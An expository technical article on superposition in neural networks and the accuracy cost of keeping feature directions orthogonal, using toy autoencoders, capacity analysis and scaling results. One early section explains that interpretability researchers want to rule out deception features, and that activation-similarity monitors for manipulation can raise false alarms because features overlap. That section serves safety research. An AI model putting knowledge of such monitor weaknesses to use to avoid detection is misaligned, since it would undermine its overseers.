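# The costs of forcing neural networks to keep their concepts orthogonal

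## What does it mean to impose orthogonal structure on a network that uses superposition?

An artificial neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, one from each neuron, so a layer with m neurons represents every input as a point in an m-dimensional space. Many properties of the input correspond to directions in that space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

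A space with m dimensions has room for only m orthogonal directions, meaning directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent many more properties than that by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Overlap makes it hard to isolate one property inside a network, so some people who work on AI safety want to train networks whose directions stay orthogonal. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse the network becomes.

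### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French". Its feature direction is the vector along which the activations move when the property is present. If feature i has value fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. When the features are sparse, meaning rarely active, most terms in the sum are zero on any one input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this description in *Toy Models of Superposition* and studied it in very small networks. The definition of a feature is less settled. They considered three and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular. The sum is also an approximation. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite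 representations that no single direction captures, and they treat the linear description as holding in some settings.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must hold five features. Give each feature a direction of length 1, and point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. To read feature 1, a later layer can take the inner product of the activations with w₁. If feature 1 alone is active, with value 1, the reading is 1. If its neighbor, feature 2, is active as well, the reading is 1.31, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) works out, because the two directions are 72° apart and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. A feature two corners away, at 144°, would instead pull the reading down to 0.19. For directions of length 1 the general formula is

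reading of feature i = fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

A network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at once. When only feature 1 is active, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Neurons with a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU activation function subtract 0.31 from each reading and set negative results to zero, leaving only feature 1, at 0.69. Larger weights can restore its size. Elhage and colleagues found their small networks doing roughly this. The method fails when many features are active at once. If all five have the same value, their vectors cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when no features are active.

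In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) say a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with at least one other direction in the set, and if a single decoder can recover every feature to within a chosen error. Elhage and colleagues instead define superposition as linear dependence among the directions, which is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. For example, two features at 60° in a plane are in superposition only under the first definition, because they overlap but are linearly independent, even though the plane has room for them to be orthogonal.

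Features in a wide layer can overlap much less than they do in the pentagon. The number of almost orthogonal directions, whose inner products stay below a small fixed limit, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical lower bound, the Welch bound, on the largest overlap among d unit directions in m dimensions: √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.016, though the largest overlap in a trained network may be well above that.

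Researchers are still uncertain how much large language models rely on superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition in these models a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, but such neurons can also arise for other reasons.

### Why safety researchers want separate features

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Testing behavior cannot prove this, but a complete list of the model's features might help, because researchers could then check every one. The claim they had in mind was that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the pathways through which a network computes its output. They did not expect to find that a model has no deception feature at all, since a model that represents the world has to represent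 the bad behavior in it. If every feature has its own neuron, researchers can list the features by listing the neurons, but under superposition they don't even know in advance how many features there are.

One might monitor a model for manipulation by comparing its current activations with those from known examples and raising an alarm when the two vectors point in similar directions. Elhage and colleagues warn that this similarity can mislead, because unrelated features may have positive inner products. In the pentagon, an alarm for feature 1 with a threshold of 0.3 goes off whenever feature 2 is active alone.

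Superposition causes the most trouble for editing. Deleting feature 1 from the pentagon means removing every activation vector's component along w₁, which collapses the plane to a line. Feature 2 keeps 95 percent of its length and feature 3 keeps 59 percent, but both now point the same way, so a later layer can tell them apart only by size. The same happens to features 4 and 5, which point the opposite way. If the directions were orthogonal, deleting one would leave the others unchanged. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that changing one feature in superposition inevitably disturbs others. The size of the disturbance depends on the overlaps, and in a wide layer with almost orthogonal features a single edit may do little harm.

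There are two broad responses to superposition, which can be combined. One is to leave the network alone and work out its feature directions after training. The other is to train a network that has less superposition, though Elhage and colleagues expected "a large performance cost" for a fixed number of neurons. The argument for doing so anyway is that a structure chosen in advance is easier to use than one found afterwards. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) argues this from experiments on small networks that encode colors. With labels on less than 0.1 percent of the data, training fixed the directions of a few concepts, and suppressing one of them then had little effect on the rest.

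### Five constraints with similar names

"Orthogonal", "decorrelated" and "disentangled" describe constraints on different objects, though they are often used interchangeably. In the table, W is the matrix whose d columns are the feature directions and whose m rows each correspond to a neuron.

| Constraint | What it restricts | Condition | Can features still overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Statistics of the activations across inputs | Covariance matrix equals the identity | Yes |
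| Orthogonal features | Angles between feature directions | WᵀW is diagonal | No |
| Alignment with neurons | Position of each feature direction | Each feature has one neuron to itself | No |
| Disentanglement | Relation of coordinates to the factors behind the data | Separate coordinates track separate factors | Yes, for properties finer than the factors |
| Weight orthogonality | Rows of a layer's weight matrix | Rows have zero inner products | Yes |

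Whitening is a linear map that gives every coordinate variance 1 and removes the correlations between coordinates. Removing only the correlations is called decorrelation. Whitening requires a sample of the activations but no knowledge of the features. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a matrix M whitens them whenever MᵀM = Σ⁻¹. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition, because any rotation of whitened data is still white.

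Orthogonality between features is harder to impose because one first has to know their directions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) emphasizes that orthogonality also depends on how one measures angles. In a layer without its own nonlinearity, one can apply any invertible linear map to the activations and undo it in the next layer's weights. This changes the angles but not the function the network computes. If the feature directions are linearly independent, some such map makes them all orthogonal. No map can do so when there are more features than dimensions, which is when the constraint forces the network to give something up.

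Alignment with neurons matters only where the neurons' axes are special. An activation function such as ReLU makes them special because it acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum of vectors that its layers read from and add to, has no such axes, so it makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate there has a clean meaning.

Disentanglement comes from older research that assumes a few underlying factors generate the data. Chan (2024), in *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, observes that this work nearly always assumes fewer factors than dimensions, so many of its methods address only the easier case where nothing needs to overlap. In Chan's example of a library, a disentangled representation might have one coordinate for a book's language and another for its genre, but the superposition literature would count "is in English",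 "is in Hindi" and "is in French" as separate features. If a single number encodes the language, those features all lie on one line, so the representation can be perfectly disentangled with respect to the factors even though these features overlap completely.

Weight orthogonality applies to the matrix that maps one layer to the next. If the rows of a square matrix are orthogonal and of equal length, its columns are orthogonal too. A matrix with more columns than rows can have orthogonal rows, but its columns cannot all be orthogonal to one another.

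### Two worked cases

Suppose a network has two neurons, with feature A on the first and feature B on the second. If both directions are rotated by 45°, A points along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron then responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The directions are still orthogonal, however, and projecting onto either one returns that feature's value exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition is a matter of the angles between features, whereas polysemantic neurons may reflect only the choice of axes. If A and B are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the activations are white both before and after the rotation, so whitening doesn't distinguish the two arrangements either.

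Such neurons can serve a purpose in the network's computation. Chan describes a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y, by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that fire when either is large, and might suspect superposition even though the network has enough dimensions to represent both numbers separately. Chan still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models. A method that gives every neuron a clear meaning may therefore have undone a rotation, which takes away no capacity, or it may have removed real overlap between features, which takes away capacity the network was using.

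The pentagon shows the opposite failure. Its five directions are (cos θ, sin θ) for θ = 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The squared cosines add up to 5/2, as do the squared sines, and the products of cosine and sine add up to zero. So WWᵀ = (5/2)I, where I is the identity, and the two rows of W are orthogonal. If the features are independent and each has variance σ², the covariance matrix of the activations is σ²WWᵀ, or (5σ²/2)I. The two neurons are therefore uncorrelated and have equal variance, and rescaling makes them white. Yet all ten pairs of features overlap, five with inner product 0.31 and five with −0.81. A network with this layer would pass tests for whitening and weight orthogonality while holding two and a half times as many features as it has dimensions.

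Whitening does constrain the total overlap among the pentagon's directions. Shi and colleagues show that the squared overlaps among d unit directions in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least d(d − m)/m, which is 7.5 for the pentagon. The directions reach that minimum exactly when WWᵀ = (d/m)I, which is also the condition under which independent features of equal variance give uncorrelated activations of equal variance. So under these assumptions whitening minimizes the total squared overlap, but the overlap vanishes only if there are no more features than dimensions.

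Real features are often correlated, and whitening can then make orthogonal feature directions overlap. Suppose two features lie on separate neurons, so their directions are orthogonal, and their activations each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, as might happen with "mentions Christmas" and "mentions December". Because MᵀM = Σ⁻¹, every whitening matrix M moves the two directions to a cosine of −0.6, an angle of about 127°. The map is invertible, so no information is lost, but a reading along one feature's direction now picks up the other. The accuracy a network loses when its activations are whitened may therefore be poor evidence of how much it would lose if its features were made orthogonal.

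### Sparse autoencoders

To find feature directions after training, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds h as Dz, a weighted sum of a few columns of the matrix D. Each entry of z is a latent, and its column in D is a candidate for a feature direction. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimizes ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, penalizes using many of them, and λ sets the balance. The columns of D usually have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and enlarging the columns, without becoming any sparser. This procedure doesn't change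 the original network or make its features orthogonal. The network loses no accuracy unless someone replaces h with the reconstruction, which is never perfect.

### What counts as a cost

The most direct measure is training loss, the error on the data from which a network learns. A narrow network that is prevented from overlapping its features has to drop some of them, which raises its loss. Error on new inputs, which measures generalization, can change independently of training loss. For instance, whitening removes correlations that may help a network generalize, so its error on new inputs may rise even if it fits the training data as well as before.

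Separating concepts could improve a network's robustness, which is its performance on inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to such attacks. Even if the constraint does no harm on a first task, it may affect how quickly the network learns a second one, or how much of the first it then forgets.

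The last drawback involves compute, the amount of arithmetic needed to train and run a network, and it can change how serious the other drawbacks seem. Elhage and colleagues guessed that a network with superposition performs like a considerably larger one without it, so comparing networks of equal width favors superposition. They added that the real limit is arithmetic rather than the number of neurons, and that an architecture that skips inactive neurons might gain much less from superposition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that building a fixed library of concepts into language models carried a small compute penalty, which appeared as a constant shift in the scaling curve over a thousandfold range of training compute. However, those models did not have to keep all their features orthogonal, which is a much stricter requirement.

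## How much does a small network lose if its features may not overlap?

The performance lost by forbidding overlap is easiest to measure in a network so small that the experimenter chooses its features. Elhage and colleagues designed such a network, and most later estimates of how much superposition helps use it or a similar one.

### The toy autoencoder

The network takes in the values of d features, compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and tries to reproduce the original values. Networks that reproduce their own input are autoencoders. The hidden layer is h = Wf, where f lists the feature values and W the feature directions. The output is

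f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each output is therefore the ReLU of the reading along that feature's direction plus a bias. Training minimizes the average of

Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ is a weight that the experimenter assigns to feature i. On each input, every feature is independently either zero or, with probability p, a random number between 0 and 1.

A trained network gives each feature its own dimension, stores it along a direction that overlaps with others, or drops it, in which case wᵢ shrinks to about zero and the bias supplies the feature's average value. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, and made each feature 30 percent less important than the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. When the features were sparser, it stored more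 than five. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the most important ones did so only when the features were sparser still.

A version without the ReLU stored only the five most important features at every level of sparsity. Storing another feature removes the error from leaving it out but adds interference with the others, and in the linear version the added interference always cancels the benefit. The ReLU changes this by setting negative interference on inactive features to zero. If only one feature is active and all its overlaps are negative, every reading is correct.

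Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from these networks by adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ on the hidden activations, which in effect drops features that fall below some level of importance. This increased the loss by an amount that depends on the data, and for two features we can calculate it by hand.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit of a set of directions as the error of the best orthogonal arrangement minus the error of the set in question, at equal width:

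S(W) = min R(W′) − R(W).

The minimum runs over all matrices W′ of the same size as W whose columns are orthogonal, with a column of zeros for each dropped feature. R is the lowest expected squared error that a chosen type of readout can achieve. If S is positive, it is the extra expected squared error that orthogonality causes in a network that would otherwise use W.

Suppose a network has a hidden layer with one dimension and must represent two independent features, A and B, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. An orthogonal code can store only one of them. If the network stores A and always outputs 0 for B, its squared error is 1 whenever B is active, so its expected error is p. The network can instead store the features as opposites, h = A − B, and read them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are right if at most one feature is active. If both are active, which happens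 with probability p², h is 0 and both readings are wrong, for a squared error of 2. The expected error is therefore 2p².

| Code | Readout | Expected squared error | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store A, drop B | Output 0 for B | p | 0.05 |
| Store A, drop B | Output the mean, p, for B | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Store A and B as opposites | Best linear readout | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Store A and B as opposites | ReLU | 2p² | 0.005 |

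With one feature in twenty active, orthogonality multiplies the error by about ten. Outputting B's mean instead of 0 helps the orthogonal code only slightly, but it moves the point where the two codes are equally good from p = 1/2 to p = 1/3.

A linear readout gains nothing from the overlap. Shi and colleagues calculate that it leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are, and the two halves add up to exactly the error from dropping one feature. A sufficiently complicated readout, however, could recover both features without error, because the code h = A + 2B takes a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B. Any figure for the superposition benefit therefore depends on the type of readout assumed.

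The better choice also depends on how important each feature is. Suppose errors on B count I times as much as errors on A. Dropping B then gives a loss of Ip(1 − p), and storing the two as opposites gives a loss of (1 + I)p², so overlap is better whenever I exceeds p/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.05 this threshold is 1/18, so the network should share its one dimension unless one feature matters at least 18 times as much as the other. Elhage and colleagues ran this experiment with features whose strength varied and with relative importance ranging from 0.1 to 10. They found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, sharing the dimension and giving it to one feature alone.

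*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) extends the argument to any number of features. If an orthogonal code drops some features, placing one of them opposite a stored feature brings a gain proportional to p and new interference proportional to p². When features are independent and sparse enough, this change always helps, so such a code is never the best one.

### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

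The gap between exact and approximate orthogonality becomes very large in wider layers. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the data contain 10,000 equally important features, of which 20 are active on a typical input. If the feature directions must be orthogonal, the layer can store only 1,000 features, so on average it misses 18 of the 20 active ones.

To store all 10,000 features, the directions have to overlap, but not by much. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap must be at least √(9,000/(1,000 × 9,999)), or about 0.03, which is an angle of 88.3°. The squared overlaps must add up to at least d(d − m)/m, which is 90,000 here. Spreading that total evenly over about 100 million ordered pairs gives 0.0009 per pair, or 0.03 squared.

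Each active feature of value 1 then adds roughly 0.03 or −0.03 to the reading of an inactive feature, and these contributions partly cancel. When every active feature has value 1, Guo and colleagues approximate the total by a normal distribution whose variance is the number of active features times the average squared overlap. For 20 active features the variance is 0.018, so the typical interference is 0.13, against a signal of 1. A later layer that counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.6 would wrongly report about 0.04 inactive features and miss about 0.02 active ones per input. That is about one mistake every 16 inputs, compared with 18 mistakes per input for the orthogonal layer.

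Features that vary in strength are harder to recover, because interference blurs the strength even when the layer correctly detects the feature. For a wide layer that stores everything, Guo and colleagues derive a total squared error of about

(2σ²E²/m) ln(d/E),

where E is the average number of active features and σ² is the variance of an active feature's value. With values spread evenly between 0 and 2, σ² is 1/3 and the error comes to about 1.7. Dropping 9,000 features costs 24. The formula is exact only in a limit where E is large, m much larger and d larger again, so the 1.7 is rough, but a gap of this size leaves room for error. Here too the nonlinear readout is essential. Shi and colleagues show that for independent features of equal variance, the error of any linear readout is at least that of dropping d − m features.

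What a requirement of near-orthogonality costs depends on the limit it sets. Ten thousand random directions in 1,000 dimensions will almost always have overlaps below 0.2, so a limit of 0.2 need not exclude any features. For a strict limit μ, below 1/√m, one can rearrange the Welch bound to find the largest number of features that could possibly fit:

d ≤ m(1 − μ²)/(1 − mμ²).

In 1,000 dimensions, limiting the overlap between features to 0.03 allows at most 9,991 features, a limit of 0.02 at most 1,666, and a limit of 0.01 at most 1,111. Tightening the limit from 0.03 to 0.02 removes most of the extra capacity that overlap provides. A designer who insists on overlaps well below 1/√m, the typical overlap between random directions in m dimensions, gives up almost as much capacity as one who requires exact orthogonality.

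Elhage and colleagues expected that a mild penalty on superposition could slightly reduce the overlap between features without noticeably harming performance. They point out that at the end of training the loss is at a minimum with respect to the amount of superposition, so a small change in that amount barely affects the loss.

The loss also depends on how crowded the layer is. Guo and colleagues trained toy autoencoders of varying width on 10,000 equally frequent features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions but still dropped many. Above a critical width, the networks stored every feature. This width grows roughly in proportion to E ln(d/E), where E is the number of active features and d is the total number of features. For 20 active features, the formula gives about 124, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant of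 order one. Far below the critical width, even a network whose features may overlap does little better than one that stores nothing, so forbidding overlap makes little difference.

Well above the critical width, the error of the overlapping network falls in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the width m from 1,000 to 2,000 halves the error. The same doubling lets an orthogonal network store 1,000 more features, so it leaves out 8,000 instead of 9,000, and its error falls by only 11 percent.

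### Feature capacity

When features differ in importance, an orthogonality constraint harms some of them more than others. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analyze this by treating a layer's dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that is orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. The capacities in a layer add up to at most m. In the pentagon, for instance, each of the five features has a capacity of 2/5, for a total of 2. Ten thousand features spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions have a capacity of 1/10 each.

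In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for any two features with fractional capacities. Otherwise, the network could improve by moving some capacity from one to the other. A feature gets a whole dimension if even its last increment of capacity reduces the loss faster than this common rate, and gets nothing if even the first increment reduces it more slowly. Features share dimensions only when returns to capacity diminish. When returns increase, the best allocation gives each feature either a whole dimension or none, so an orthogonality constraint does not increase the loss.

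Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly which features share dimensions in a network with quadratic activation functions that has to compute Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. They assume the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The result depends on the kurtosis k, which for such features is the average of fᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually zero but occasionally large. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions. If k is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ depends on how many dimensions are available.

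If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis k is 9/(5p), so features can share dimensions once p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 36, and features can share dimensions even if one is 17 times as important as another.

Their loss formula also shows how much loss orthogonality adds. With two equally important features and one neuron, an orthogonal network stores one feature and drops the other, for a loss of k − 1, where k is the kurtosis. The best network that shares the neuron between the features has a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Both losses are 2 at a kurtosis of 3, but at a kurtosis of 36 the orthogonal network's loss is 35 and the shared network's is 3.8.

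On this account, forced orthogonality harms only the features of intermediate importance, which would otherwise have shared dimensions. The most important features would have had their own dimensions anyway, and the network would have dropped the least important ones. Numerical experiments with ReLU and with GeLU, a smoother activation function, gave a similar overall pattern, although the exact threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model. The assumption that features are independent matters more, because overlap between correlated features can have quite different effects.

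A network may lose nothing by meeting a weaker requirement, that features overlap only within groups that are orthogonal to one another. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any layer using its full capacity already has this structure. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often formed many small groups, such as opposite pairs and triangles. Someone who could accept features mixed in twos or threes would then have no reason to require complete separation. But the size of the groups depends on the network. In the quadratic model, all the features that shared dimensions formed a single large group.

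### Computing with overlapping features

An autoencoder only has to store features and return them. The layers of a working network also compute new features from old ones, and overlap helps less with computing than with storing. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute many logical ANDs at once, each true when two particular input features are both active. It finds that n neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with n, but can compute only about n²/log n features.

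The limit comes from a counting argument. A network's parameters have to specify which list of d′ ANDs it computes, and this takes on the order of d′ log d′ bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with an n × n weight matrix, and a fixed number of bits per weight, its parameters hold on the order of n² bits. So n must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to this limit, with about √d′ log d′ neurons.

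A network with a separate neuron for each output would need d′ neurons. For a million outputs, the square root of d′ is 1,000, which must still be multiplied by a logarithmic factor and an unknown constant. The possible saving in neurons is therefore large, though far smaller than for storage. The saving in parameters is doubtful, because a neuron that computes a single AND needs only two incoming weights and a bias. This affects whether a wider network can make up for keeping its features separate.

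These results rest on strong assumptions. The construction allows only a small, fixed number of active inputs, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with that number. The lower limit applies to an architecture that can perform any task in the family, given the right parameters. Shi and colleagues note that a network built for one task may need fewer neurons.

The results also don't imply that training will find such an efficient network. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy model of the same AND problem did not approach the theoretical limits, because the experiment restricted the number of neurons but allowed many parameters. Elhage and colleagues had more success with a different task, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the trained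 network shared neurons between features and handled more than 40.

Later experiments, which Shi and colleagues review, are less encouraging for superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the setup had accidentally mixed the features in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

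Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others, so forbidding shared neurons would not have made it perform worse. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. So whether overlap helps a network compute may depend on which errors its training penalizes most.

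### How the price changes with width

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, a pattern called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition partly explains this pattern. They trained toy autoencoders on features of unequal frequency. In most experiments, the i-th most common feature was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. With strong weight decay, superposition was weak, and in the cleanest cases the networks dropped all but about m of the most frequent features, where m is the number of hidden dimensions. When the researchers reversed the decay, pushing every feature's vector towards length 1, the networks stored all the features with overlap.

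Under weak superposition, the loss was nearly proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If α is greater than 1, the loss then falls as 1/m^(α − 1), which is very slow when α is close to 1. Under strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because the average squared overlap between directions is about 1/m. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. This comparison comes close to directly measuring how much reducing overlap increases the loss. The match with the frequency of dropped features suggests that the increase came mainly from dropping them, rather than from some other effect of weight decay.

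Liu and colleagues measured an exponent α close to 1 for the frequencies of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If the frequencies of 10,000 features fall off in a similar way, in proportion to 1/i, an orthogonal layer with 1,000 dimensions that keeps the most common features misses 24 percent of all activations, compared with 90 percent when all features are equally common. Doubling the width to 2,000 dimensions only reduces this to 16 percent, whereas it would halve the loss of a network with strong superposition. The orthogonal layer's loss therefore grows relative to that of such a network as both get wider, at least until there are nearly as many dimensions as features.

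To test the prediction on real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The agreement is suggestive but indirect. They treated each token as one feature and measured overlaps only in each model's last matrix, which converts activations into predictions. Wider models are usually deeper too, and some of their loss comes from how they process features rather than how they store them, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that this part shrinks at a similar rate. They did not compare these models with language models trained to avoid superposition, so the fit does not show how much performance a language model would lose by avoiding it.

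Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, whereas researchers who want separate features try to reduce it. But they add that models with equal loss and different amounts of superposition may differ in other abilities, such as reasoning.

### Benefits without general support

All these estimates concern how much error a network makes at a given width. A network might also lose other things without superposition, but there is little evidence that it does. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalization or performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, or that it reduces how many examples or parameters a network needs or how much arithmetic it takes to run once trained. Superposition hasn't been shown to make networks more robust in general either, and in toy models it makes them easier to attack.

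Superposition may speed up training. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which a small network learned to imitate another. When the learner had to store features in superposition, the exponent that sets how fast its loss fell during training was up to ten times as large as when it learned the features one after another. Nobody has yet shown a comparable effect in language models.

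## Does overlap between related features help a model?

Most toy models of superposition assume that features are independent, so interference is pure noise. Real features, such as "mentions Christmas" and "mentions December", are often correlated. If these two point in similar directions, an active feature raises the reading of the other, which tends to be active too.

Suppose a hidden layer has one dimension for two features, December and Christmas, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. An orthogonal code stores December, drops Christmas and always outputs the average for Christmas, which gives an expected squared error of 1. The network could instead give both features the same direction, with a length of 0.71 each, and estimate each feature as the average of the two. The total error is then 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If the features were independent, the error would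 be 1, the same as dropping one of them. So even a linear readout can benefit from overlap when features are correlated.

### Bag-of-words superposition

Prieto and colleagues studied this effect with correlations from real text. They took passages of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia and recorded which of 10,000 common words occur in each. This gave them about 1.6 million lists of 10,000 zeros and ones, which they used to train the toy autoencoder. Each word counts as a feature, so they knew all the features in advance.

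In a network with 200 hidden dimensions, the vectors of related words formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto the plane in which they varied most. The data already contain this circle, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they usually come up. No two months were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still explained 98 percent of their variance. Clusters and circles also appeared with a second collection of text and in a two-layer transformer trained to list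 the words it had seen so far.

A network can rely heavily on context to reconstruct a word, as one did with "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, because helpful interference from the band members' surnames and other related words raised the output for "Beatles". Context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the held-out passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU filtered out the harmful interference by keeping the output low.

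### How interference adds to the signal

The mechanism is easiest to see in an autoencoder without the ReLU. Its best solution is to project the data onto their top m principal components, the m orthogonal directions in which they vary most. The reading of feature i is its signal, ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ, plus interference. It must also equal the true value fᵢ minus some reconstruction error εᵢ, so

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ − εᵢ.

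If the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, the projection loses nothing and εᵢ is zero. The interference is then exactly proportional to the feature's value, and it makes up the part of the reading that doesn't come from the signal.

Suppose the value of each month follows a cosine curve over the year, peaking in that month and reaching its lowest point six months away. The covariance matrix then has rank 2, however many months there are. If the twelve month vectors are spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each with a squared length of 1/6, then each month's own value supplies one sixth of its reading. The other eleven months together supply five sixths, so all twelve readings are exact.

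This solution also needs much smaller weights. The squared lengths of the twelve vectors add up to 2, and in general they add up to m, the number of dimensions. A network that filters out interference needs vectors of length close to 1 to keep each feature's own signal strong enough, so their squared lengths add up to about d, the number of features it represents. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 for this solution and as much as 10,000 for the network that filters. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so it favors the clustered arrangement.

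This seems to conflict with experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which strong weight decay made toy networks drop features. The results probably differ because the artificial features in those experiments had no shared structure, so the networks could not lower their weights by letting features support one another.

Real text is only approximately low-rank, so some error remains for the ReLU to reduce. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to their chosen standard. Another 4,073 words met the standard only with a nonlinear decoder.

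The structure disappears as the layer gets wider. When m reaches d, every feature can have its own orthogonal direction of length 1. The signal then supplies the whole reading, and any interference is an error. Prieto and colleagues observed this with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it mostly placed them in opposite pairs and filtered out the interference, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. In the Wikipedia data, the months became nearly orthogonal at a width where the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Overlap between related features is therefore a response to limited width, and it disappears in a wide enough layer without an orthogonality constraint.

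### What an orthogonality constraint would remove

In a narrow layer, the orthogonality constraint would prevent related features from helping each other. An orthogonal code for 10,000 words in 200 dimensions stores only 200 words. If the network must read each word with the same vector that stored it, as these autoencoders do, it can only output an average for the other 9,800. "Beatles" would need its own dimension or would not be reconstructed. Prieto and colleagues did not train an orthogonal network for comparison, so their experiments establish the mechanism but not how much it improves accuracy.

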